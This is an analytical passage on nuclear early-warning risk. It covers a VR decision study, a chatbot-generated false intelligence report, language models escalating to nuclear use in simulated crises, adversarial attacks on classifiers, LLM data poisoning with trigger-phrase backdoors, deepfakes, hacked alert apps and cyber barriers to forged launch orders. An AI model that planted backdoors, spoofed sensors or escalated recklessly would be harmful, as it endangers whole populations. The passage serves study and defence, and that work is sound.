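The president cannot inspect a sensor reading and must rely on how other people and machines have interpreted it. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH) built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation of that position. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, early-warning systems in the simulation report that nuclear missiles are heading for the United States. The participant has 15 minutes to decide how to respond, with a choice of retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people.

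According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Kütt and Weiner ran one experiment and two controlled observations from September to December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. VirtualUncle's *You have full control of the United States’ arsenal of nuclear weaponry* quotes their comments to the Guardian on the results. Kütt said most people picked an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond. Weiner said participants wished they knew more or found something unclear, but felt pressure to decide anyway.

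The finding about that pressure is the most relevant to false alarms. Doubt did not lead most participants to wait, although waiting was the only choice that would have been harmless if the warning had been wrong. The simulation may have given them more time than a president would have. Blair's timetable allows a president seven minutes at most, though the two periods may not start at the same point. Weiner and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes.

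The study is weaker evidence on what a real president would do. The participants were students and policy professionals who had not spent years in high office, and they knew that nobody would die. The menu of strike options may also have suggested that a strike was expected. Weiner has said, in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, that the project also aims to raise awareness of the dangers of current US nuclear policy. That aim is a reason for other teams to repeat the study with different scenarios, though it does not invalidate the results. Those teams could compare their results with the transcripts of participants' actions and interviews that Weiner and Kütt deposited in a research archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

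### How a chatbot's mistake became an official report

In the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the case that September in a story by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the sequence that CNN reported:

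1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, then circulated it.
4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air.
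5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had got the cargo wrong, and the military called the operation off.

The error got much of its credibility from the third step. Commanders treat the standard format as a sign of reliability because it normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence. This time the format came from the same kind of tool that had made the mistake. The commanders apparently did not know that they were relying on a machine, so they were not showing automation bias in the usual sense. If anyone showed that bias, it was the analyst, and everyone further along worked from the result.

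The mixture of sources probably also made the claim easier to believe. A conclusion drawn from both public records and intercepted communications seems to have two independent sources, even if software has misread one or combined them wrongly. The timing helped too. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel* notes that the war had begun over Washington's vow to keep nuclear weapons out of Iran's hands, so the military had reason to look for such a cargo.

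Officials could catch the mistake because they could go back to the underlying intelligence. They also had time, and they could recall the aircraft. Public accounts do not explain why anyone took a second look, so it is unclear whether a routine check worked or the military was lucky. Intelligence experts quoted in Hindustan Times said the US government has no single standard for verifying information from such tools.

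CNN's account depends on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the regional special operations command, whose intelligence the analyst had used, did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a personal judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding with protests rather than force.

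The story supports Shanahan's concern about ordinary military intelligence, though it did not involve nuclear command systems. A nuclear crisis would leave less time to catch such an error.

### What language models do in simulated crises

If people defer to machines and leaders tend to escalate under pressure, would an AI decide any better? In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The three language models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns.

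In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other side's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

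| Highest level reached, as a share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages are based on only 14 results per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent means two games and Gemini's 7 per cent means one. The simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by escalating choices that were already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The second row may also overstate nuclear use. The scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above the use of tactical weapons, so a model that went straight to the threat would apparently count as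 having passed the lower level.

The models never chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. When they reduced the violence, they still kept their demands. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since the opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline made defeat final after a certain turn, which gave a losing side a reason to gamble. The result resembles the effect of time pressure on people, although the model had no less time to think. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

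*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models in a more controlled way. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, such as one stating that the state's survival was at risk. Eight models answered each version five times, with the options in random order.

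In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne's figures are for whole games and Jensen's are for single decisions. If turns were independent, even an 8 per cent chance of a nuclear threat or strike at each turn would produce at least one in about 71 per cent of 15-turn games. The rest of the difference may come from the studies' designs, since Payne's models played to win against an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen's advised on one situation at a time.

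The five answers to an identical question all agreed in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. This inconsistency would be a serious weakness in an adviser, and users would rarely notice it. An officer who asked once would see one recommendation with a plausible reason, and would not learn that the same model might have recommended something else if asked again. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, but few people would have time to do so in a crisis.

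Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the paper, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. The facts of a crisis are the same in any language, so this is further evidence that the models' answers reflect patterns in the training text as well as the situation.

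Comparisons between people and language models do not clearly favour either. An earlier study, cited by both Payne and Jensen and colleagues, found that language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But most of Weiner and Kütt's volunteers escalated too. In a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, described in Scientific American, about 56 per cent of people approved of a nuclear strike on Iran that would kill 100,000 Iranians to save 20,000 American troops. About 48 per cent approved if the strike would kill two million. Leaders in real crises have been far more restrained than these surveys and simulations suggest, as no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

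That gap is one reason to doubt that simulated play predicts how people or machines would really behave. Players face no consequences, and games and novels about nuclear crises usually involve escalation, so a language model may just be repeating that pattern. The researchers also decided which options to offer and what counted as winning. A real military system would have different instructions, data and training, and no government has said that it plans to let a chatbot choose whether to launch.

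The simulations are more useful as a warning about relying on a model's advice. They show that a model can seem cautious in one set of tests and become aggressive when the framing changes. Officials who had seen only the cautious behaviour would have little reason to check the model's advice.

### When a human check is real

A human check on a warning is real if the person would probably act differently when the machine is wrong. To do so, the person must be able to see some sign of the error. Cadets in the easier rounds could look at the wings and tail for themselves, duty officers in November 1979 could compare NORAD's display with direct sensor data, and the officials who stopped the boarding could go back to the intelligence behind the report. None of this evidence had passed through the faulty step. Petrov seems to have had no such evidence, and doubted the alarm only because it looked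 wrong to him.

By this standard, the same person can be a real check on one part of a decision and only a nominal check on another. Missile crews can verify an order's codes but not whether the attack that prompted it is real, and a president can judge whether retaliation would be wise but can hardly tell whether the sensors are right. Requiring human approval for every launch would keep both the crews and the president in place but give them no new evidence to examine.

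People who have evidence that a machine is wrong also need time to use it and the freedom to act on it without severe consequences. An officer who reports a false alarm has followed the procedure, but one who holds back a real warning may have helped to lose a war. Most people would therefore report a doubtful warning unless their orders clearly allowed them to question it. This can cause several checks in a row to fail if each person assumes that someone higher up will have better information.

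Officials could measure how well people catch a machine's errors by planting errors in exercises and counting how many the crew notices. The November 1979 alarm shows why they would have to keep such tests well away from live systems. The results would somewhat overstate people's performance, since people in an exercise expect something to go wrong. Still, a crew that missed half the planted errors would be unlikely to do better in a real alarm.

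## How could an adversary fake an attack?

An adversary could fake an attack by feeding false data into the live system, which is called spoofing. The sensors, computers and crews would all do their jobs, but on false inputs. If the deception worked, the country's own leaders would give the launch order, so the adversary would not need control of a single weapon. A spoofer would try to cause the kind of mistake Russian radar crews made in January 1995, when they correctly detected a real rocket but misjudged what it was.

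An adversary could introduce false inputs through the physical signal, the data link, the software that merges sensor data, that software's training data, or the news and intelligence that reach the leader. No public record shows anyone doing this to a nuclear warning system. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) called AI's impact on nuclear security "largely theoretical". The evidence on spoofing still comes mostly from laboratories, civilian hacks and reasoning about how warning systems work.

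### Signals and messages

To fake the physical signal, an adversary would have to put something in front of the sensors that gives off the right heat or returns the right echo. A warning satellite detects a missile by its hot plume, which climbs and then goes out when the motor stops. Imitating a mass attack would take many such plumes, rising from places where the supposed attacker keeps its missiles, and it is hard to see how anyone but that country could produce them. A single ambiguous launch would be far easier to stage but less believable as the start of a war.

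The data link carries readings from the sensors to the command posts. An adversary who inserted false data there would not have to imitate a rocket, and the data could look as real as the simulated attack of November 1979. Reaching the link would usually require breaking into a military network. A common defence is authentication, in which the sender attaches a code that only it can compute and the receiver rejects any message without a valid one. This stops an outsider from inventing messages, but not a faulty or compromised computer that holds the key. Governments keep secret how thoroughly their nuclear networks use authentication.

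### Inputs that fool a classifier

An adversary could also target the software that sorts and merges sensor readings. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier err, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, recalls that researchers got image-recognition software to mistake school buses for ostriches and 3D models of turtles for rifles. A person recognises a cat by its ears and whiskers, but the software may rely on scattered pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person. An attacker can change those patterns without changing what a person sees.

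*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports one of the stronger recent results, a cheap attack using near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of what people can see. The attack had consistently high success rates in both digital and physical tests. It also let the researchers choose which wrong answer the software gave. A spoofer would need that control, because a warning system that mistook a cloud for a flock of birds would not raise an alarm. Existing defences failed, but the researchers' own detector achieved an F1 score of up to 99 per cent. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

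Such results carry over only weakly to missile warning. The near-infrared attack needed up to 65 per cent fewer queries, or trial inputs, than earlier ones, but an outsider would have great difficulty sending even one query to a nuclear warning system and seeing its response. Tricks that work on ordinary cameras also do not transfer directly to thermal cameras, which, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains, record thermal radiation rather than reflected light.

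Much of the research on heat-detecting cameras is about hiding people from them. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) presents a better way to do this and criticises earlier studies for measuring success inconsistently. *AdvDyn* (2026) says that earlier infrared attacks relied mostly on fixed patterns of heat and had fundamental problems outside the laboratory. It presents a panel built from 24 small devices that can change how much heat they radiate without changing temperature. This is an advance, but hiding something from a camera is very different from making a satellite detect a rising rocket that does not exist.

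The gap is just as wide for radar. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on software that recognises objects in radar images of the ground. Early-warning radars instead track moving objects by their position and speed.

The laboratory work is better evidence of a general weakness, which is that a classifier can score well in ordinary tests and still fail on an input designed to fool it. Tamburrini therefore wants people to check the output of any AI in early warning carefully, but he acknowledges that this might use up the minutes the software saved.

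### Corrupting what the software learns

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. The attacker may want to make the model perform worse in general, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they do not include the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase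 followed by gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the text used to train the largest models. These results suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models much harder to poison.

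Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than reporting a false attack, and more complex behaviours might require more documents.

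A missile-warning classifier would also learn from different data than language models, which learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. As Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations points out in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), software for detecting a nuclear attack would probably have to learn from missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. To poison that data, an adversary would need to reach the people who collect the records or write the simulations. The dataset would also be far smaller than the web, so 250 strange entries might stand out, though nobody has published how many entries such an attack would take.

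The poisoning result applies more directly to the chatbots that intelligence analysts use. A backdoor could in principle cause an error like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo, but at a time the attacker chooses.

### Deepfakes around the president

Dumbacher is most concerned about deepfakes, which are convincingly altered or generated images, videos or recordings. When a warning arrives, she writes, American officials try to verify it from classified and public sources, which might include satellite data on military bases, recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news. Officers and political appointees then decide what to pass up the chain. A fake could enter at any of these points, or it could bypass them, because President Trump sees deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them.

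She argues that misleading a president for even a few minutes could be disastrous. A fake video might cause an American president to mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on American allies.

People have already faked leaders' words in wartime. In 2022 a deepfake showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and in 2023 another appeared to show President Putin declaring a full mobilisation. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons* reports that somebody also imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. It also describes AI-generated half-truths that circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan, two nuclear powers, in May 2025. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that a Russian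 disinformation campaign in October 2022 about a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material, risked a war between NATO and Russia.

An experiment in late 2025 suggests that military experience offers little protection against fabricated video. In a fictional war, NATO gave experienced planners accurate situation reports and a fake news video. They repeatedly ignored the reports and ordered military action because of the video, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*. The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the fakes and sells software for detecting them, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The simulated war was also conventional, and the planners did not have to confirm a missile warning.

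Dumbacher's argument is strongest when the sensors have raised an ambiguous alarm, because a fake video could change how leaders interpret it. The argument is weakest when the sensors show nothing, since a video cannot make a missile appear on radar. In the earlier example of a system with two serious false alarms a year, leaders who think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that day will put the chance that an alarm is real at about 15 per cent. If a fake recording persuades them that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, they will put the chance that the same alarm is real at about 64 per cent.

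A fake may not have to persuade anyone. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. If so, a flood of contradictory videos could use up the time officials need to resolve the alarm. A leader could try to resolve it by calling the other side, but fake voices might make that harder too. Murphy (2026) asks in *Lost Signals* whether leaders can still trust the crisis hotlines that governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

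### Fake nuclear alerts in Ukraine and Russia

On the night of 1 November 2026, hackers sent fake warnings of nuclear attack through public alert apps in Ukraine and Russia. The first came at 10:47 p.m. in Kyiv through Air Alert, an app that many Ukrainians use to decide when to take shelter. Cybernews' *Hackers send fake nuclear attack alerts in Ukraine and Russia* counts 122 false alerts in about seven minutes. The alerts warned of radiation, chemical attack and street fighting, and one warned of an incoming Russian Oreshnik, a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Ukraine's air force publicly denied the threat at 11:02 p.m.

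About three hours after the first Ukrainian alert, the Russian Emergencies Ministry's app warned users in 33 regions of a nuclear attack on the whole country. The message was full of profanity and named the P1-SUN, a Ukrainian drone for shooting down other drones, as the warheads' carrier. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Warn-Apps in der Ukraine und Russland gehackt* called this technically hard to imagine.

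CBS News' *Ukraine and Russia's emergency alert apps both hacked* reports that the Russian ministry said the attackers had exploited a vulnerability in the app's administrative panel. The Ukrainian developers spoke only of "unauthorized interference". ABP Live's *Ukraine Air Raid Alert App Hacked* reports that loudspeakers in the Lviv region also broadcast the false radiation warning.

Most people seem to have stayed calm. Interaksyon's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026) reports that Kyiv residents told Reuters they had quickly realised the messages were false, and others checked the news on Telegram. But The News International's *Ukraine emergency app sends fake nuclear and chemical attack alerts* describes one woman in Kyiv as "briefly terrified". Officials in both countries sent people to other official channels while they repaired the apps.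 The longer-term harm may be to trust. Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia and Ukraine emergency apps hacked with fake nuclear alerts* mentions a Russian who deleted the app and asked what would have happened if the warning had been real.

Reuters could not verify who was responsible for either hack. Ukraine's air force blamed Russia for the hack in Ukraine, while Russian media reported that a group called Hitcore had claimed it. Atesh, a pro-Ukrainian group, publicised the hack in Russia on Telegram. The second hack may have been retaliation for the first, but Cybernews says it is unclear whether they were connected. Hackers had staged similar hoaxes before. Reuters' *Hackers prompt fake air-strike alerts in Russia* (2023) reported that hackers made Russian broadcasters issue a false missile warning in February 2023. The Independent's *Fake 'nuclear bomb' alert on TV and radio scares Russians*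 (2023) described a map that hackers put on television in March, which showed Russia turning red after a supposed strike.

A civilian alert app passes warnings to the public. It does not supply early-warning data from satellites or radar to the commanders who would decide on a nuclear response. A Ukrainian air force spokesman said that Air Alert had no connection to military command systems and that the hack had not affected security operations. The break-ins are therefore poor evidence about the security of nuclear networks. A more convincing hoax could still matter indirectly, for example if millions of people went to shelters and the other side mistook this for preparation for war. The first false alert in November came at a bad time in this respect, twelve minutes before a local ceasefire in southern Ukraine expired.

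### Who would gain?

A nuclear power has little reason to fake an attack that appears to be its own, because the retaliation would fall on its territory. Russia, for example, would not benefit from convincing Washington that Russian missiles were on their way. A third party that wants two other countries to fight would have more reason to provoke a launch.

Johnson and Krabill describe a fictional case in which State A uses hackers to release fake footage of State B's commanders plotting to strike State C. The footage enters State C's AI-assisted intelligence system, State C escalates, and State B responds with a strike. State A would gain if the war ruined two rivals, but it could not control how far the war spread. It would also risk fallout, economic collapse and, if either victim discovered the plot, revenge. Governments able to deceive nuclear sensors usually have a great deal to lose,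 and a small group with nothing to lose would probably lack the skill, although it could make a deepfake.

An adversary who faked an attack would more plausibly want to see how the other side's forces react, exhaust their crews or embarrass their government than start a war. Johnson and Krabill note that a false alert could lead forces to raise their readiness even if crews eventually detect the deception. A fake meant only to cause an alert could escalate further than the adversary intended, especially if it coincided with a real missile test or a technical fault.

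An adversary might also create false alarms so that people stop believing warnings. In the earlier example, about 1 serious alarm in 2,000 was real. If an adversary raised the number of false alarms from two to 20 a year, only about 1 in 20,000 would be real. Crews would have good reason to be more sceptical, and officials might raise the threshold for an alert. In 1980 Brown feared the same effect from accidental false alarms. This strategy would be easier than provoking a launch because no single fake would have to be convincing for long.

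An attacker has the clearest military motive for faking calm, which means hiding real missiles from the warning system. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that a missed attack may make a nuclear first strike more likely to succeed. A ten-minute delay could let the attacker destroy missiles in their silos before a president could launch them. But hiding the attack would not protect the attacker from submarines at sea, so the benefit would be much greater against a country whose few weapons are all in known places. Researchers have studied how to hide objects from infrared cameras, but a panel that conceals a person would not conceal a rocket's exhaust.

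### Fooling two sensors at once

Independent sensors make an attack much harder to fake. The false heat signature and the false radar echoes would have to agree on where the missiles came from, how many there were and where they were going, and the echoes would have to appear at the right time after the launch. If an adversary had a 10 per cent chance of fooling the satellites and an independent 10 per cent chance of fooling the radars (both numbers are invented), the chance of fooling both would be 1 per cent.

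The same rule gives less protection against an adversary who tries to hide a real attack. Hiding it completely would also require fooling both sensors, but preventing confirmation would require fooling only one. With the same invented numbers, the adversary would have a 19 per cent chance of doing so. The other sensor would still raise an alarm, but officers who had learned to distrust unconfirmed warnings might wait too long. Making the rule for confirming attacks stricter therefore gives an attacker more to gain from silencing one sensor.

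These figures depend on the assumption that fooling one sensor does not help an adversary fool the other. Software that merges their data could make that assumption false. Tamburrini reports that a US national commission on AI recommended using AI to merge the data, partly to "validate single sensor detections". The software might catch a fake that affected only the satellites. But if officers saw only its conclusion, an adversary who could fool the software would not need to produce consistent false signals from both sensors.

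Independence also matters less when intelligence can substitute for a second sensor, as Blair says it could at NORAD. An adversary would then need to fool only the satellites and the analysts. If the analysts accepted a fake half the time, the chance of success would rise from 1 to 5 per cent.

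## How could an adversary take over part of the system?

An adversary who broke into a computer or communications link in the decision loop could read, block, alter or issue messages. Reading is usually the easiest, and issuing a launch order that crews would obey is by far the hardest. *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reported that nobody had publicly disclosed a cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system. Evidence about the risk comes instead from government reviews, tests on other weapons, equipment faults and a few accounts by former insiders.

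| Outcome | What the intruder must do | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages | Enter one useful part of the network and stay hidden | The adversary learns plans, locations or procedures |
| Blocking messages | Cut or overload every route that could carry the message | A warning or launch order arrives late or not at all |
| Altering messages | Change the data so that it still looks right to people and other computers | Leaders decide on false information, or a weapon goes to the wrong place |
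| Issuing a launch order | Send an order with valid codes and get crews to carry it out | An unauthorised launch |

Nuclear forces send the same order by several channels so that it can still arrive if one fails. An intruder might therefore find it easier to alter one message than to block every copy. Suppose there are five independent channels and an intruder has a 20 per cent chance of getting into each (both numbers are invented). The chance of getting into at least one, which is enough to read the order, is 67 per cent. The chance of getting into all five, which is necessary to block it completely, is about 1 in 3,000. An extra channel makes an order harder to block but easier to read. It also makes it easier to insert a false order, if crews will act on one that arrives by a single channel.

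### Listening in and cutting links

Spies can read messages without breaking into a computer network. In the late 1970s Soviet intelligence began bugging typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, and eventually received every keystroke from 16 of them. According to the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), the United States found out only because a friendly intelligence service told it. The board, a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, also reported that adversaries had stolen large amounts of design information about American weapons, including some that showed which processes were automated and which ones people controlled. An intruder who knows where people check messages can look for a way around those checks.

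Links can also fail even when no enemy targets them. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer, which spread to any vulnerable machine it could reach, infected the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio. For five hours operators could not see safety data about the reactor core, although the reactor was shut down at the time.

The best-known case involving nuclear weapons was a hardware fault that cut the US Air Force off from a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles in Wyoming in October 2010. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer say the outage lasted 45 minutes in one passage and nearly an hour in another. Blair wrote in the New York Times in 2017 that during the outage the launch crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's order, or seen whether somebody else was trying to fire them. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer argue that a cyberattack could have had the same effect. The outage shows that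 a single fault can cut off many missiles at once, but not that an outsider could have reached the faulty equipment.

### Changing what a computer reports

An intruder who wanted to alter messages would need to understand them well enough to know which bits to change, because most random changes would either do nothing or cause an obvious fault. The Defense Science Board notes that changing a few critical bits in a weapon's fire-control software can make the weapon useless, while changing millions elsewhere may have little effect. In June 1980 officers became suspicious of the false missile counts partly because the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. A skilled intruder would make the numbers plausible, but would still have to make them agree with the data that some sensors send directly to the command posts.

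*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper for the research institute Chatham House, lists 13 areas of a nuclear weapons system that might be open to attack, including links between command centres, the positioning data that submarines use, and the targeting information that crews load before a launch. A change to the targeting information might go unnoticed until launch. It could send a missile to the wrong target during a war, though it would not start a war by itself.

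The list shows where an attack might do harm, not where one has succeeded. The paper relies mainly on American sources because the other nuclear powers publish very little. It does cite one reported weakness. According to Blair, a review under President Obama found that Minuteman silos had vulnerabilities linked to an internet connection, which could have made the missiles' guidance systems malfunction. They threatened the "always" half of the always/never requirement, since they might have stopped missiles from working but offered no way to fire them.

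### Four barriers to a forged launch order

A forged order would have to get past several kinds of barrier, which differ in detail between weapons and countries.

- Isolated networks: the most sensitive systems are closed, so an outsider can't simply log in from the internet.
- Authentication codes: crews compare the codes in an order with codes they already hold, and reject an order that doesn't match.
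- Locks on weapons: a permissive action link is a code system that controls the locking and unlocking of a nuclear weapon. A crew that believed a false order still could not use a locked weapon without the right code.
- Two-person rules: no single person can carry out certain steps alone, so an intruder would have to deceive or recruit at least two people.

Crews check an order's codes but not the reason for it, so a forged order with valid codes would look genuine to them. An adversary who got into the network that carries the order would still have to steal or generate those codes.

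Blair gave the most worrying account of a weakness in this part of the system. In the same New York Times article, he wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon had discovered a flaw that might have let outside hackers take control of a naval radio transmitter used to send launch orders to submarines. He had learned this from interviews with military officials, and said the Navy was so alarmed that it changed its procedures so that crews would accept an unexpected launch order only if they could verify it through a second source. Unal and Lewis also describe such a rule, under which a submarine that receives an order at an unexpected time must surface to validate it.

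The account is second-hand, and nobody has published the original finding. It also doesn't establish that a hacker could have produced valid codes, so control of the transmitter might have allowed someone to block real orders but not to forge a convincing one. The change in procedure suggests that the Navy took the danger of a forged order seriously. With the five channels in the earlier example, a forger would have a 26 per cent chance of getting into at least two, compared with a 67 per cent chance of getting into at least one. The drawbacks of this extra protection are that a submarine is easier to find when it surfaces and that a genuine order might go unanswered if an attack had destroyed the second source.

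Most experts consider a forged launch order unlikely. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call it "less credible" than the other dangers they studied, though they think the risk may grow. In *Cyber Armageddon*, Unal (2018) writes that an attack on nuclear weapons systems would require "extraordinary state-level capabilities". In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay (2019) writes that the forger would have to both want a nuclear war that the weapons' owner wished to avoid and defeat safeguards designed for this situation. Like a spoofer, an outsider with the necessary skill would usually have a great deal to lose. A rogue insider would need less skill because they would already have some of the access.

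An intruder could also try to steal a weapon instead of ordering a launch. In one of Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer's scenarios, the security systems fail at a European base that stores American nuclear bombs, and weeks later at least one bomb turns out to be missing. They point to the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, when the authorities cut power to Incirlik Air Base, where the United States stored such weapons, and detained the Turkish base commander. No weapon went missing in Turkey. A thief would still have to get past the locks on the weapon itself.

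### Ways around an isolated network

Keeping a network off the internet blocks the easiest attacks, but an attacker can still get in through the people who build, repair and use it. In 2008 an infected flash drive caused a serious breach of classified US military networks. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) explains that removable media can carry malicious software into systems that have no direct internet connection. Some weapons also depend on other equipment, such as electrical systems, that may be connected to the public internet.

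An adversary could also gain access during maintenance. A submerged submarine is almost completely cut off from outside networks, but Unal and Lewis point out that it spends time in dock, where workers may attach digital equipment to test or repair its systems. If somebody has already compromised that equipment, they could use it to compromise those systems before the submarine returns to sea.

A component may already contain a hidden flaw when a supplier delivers it to the military. Secure factories make many key parts of American nuclear weapons, but Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn against assuming that all NC3 components have the same protection. The Defense Science Board found that counterfeit parts were widespread in military supply chains. These parts are evidence that inspections miss problems, but they don't show that foreign agents have planted devices in nuclear systems, because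 counterfeiters usually want money rather than access to secrets.

An insider might not need to break in. In one test that GAO reviewed, a weapon system kept out remote intruders but not insiders, according to Lygaas's report in CyberScoop. Insiders can also help an intruder by mistake, for example by connecting the wrong device. Two-person rules protect against a lone traitor where they apply, but less so if one technician can change software that both people trust.

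### What the official studies tested

Most of the direct evidence comes from conventional weapons. GAO reviewed Pentagon security tests from 2012 to 2017, mainly on weapons still under development. Testers using relatively simple tools took control of systems and often went unnoticed, partly because of poor passwords and unencrypted communications. Officials in charge of the weapons had believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some results as unrealistic.

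GAO concluded that the known weaknesses were probably a small fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme or tried the full range of attacks. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's warning that the Pentagon probably had "an entire generation of systems" whose designers hadn't adequately considered cybersecurity. But GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons, so readers can't tell whether any were nuclear. Engineers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service.

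A Defense Science Board task force looked more directly at nuclear forces in an 18-month study. It ranked attackers in six tiers. Those in the first two mainly exploit known flaws, while those in the middle two can discover new ones. Attackers in the top two can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected systems. The board placed only a few countries in this group, including the United States, Russia and China.

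The board's most important nuclear finding was that the military had not tested most of its nuclear systems from end to end against a top-tier cyberattack, although it regularly checked them for reliability. A 2007 Air Force study had assessed part of the land-based missile force, but not against the most capable attackers. The board also reported that small Pentagon teams, using tools from the internet, could disrupt military exercises so badly that organisers often had to restart them without the cyberattack. Those were general military exercises, so they show a weakness in the wider force rather than a way into NC3.

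Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer relied on expert judgement rather than tests. Their study group of former officials, military leaders and specialists met in September 2016 and June 2017. It considered scenarios involving false warnings, broken communications, sabotage through the supply chain, and loss of control of a weapon, and concluded that technical defences alone could not provide enough confidence in nuclear systems. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review described American NC3 as "assured and effective" while acknowledging new cyber threats to it. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer reply that such a statement can be true only at a particular moment, because the equipment and the attackers keep changing.

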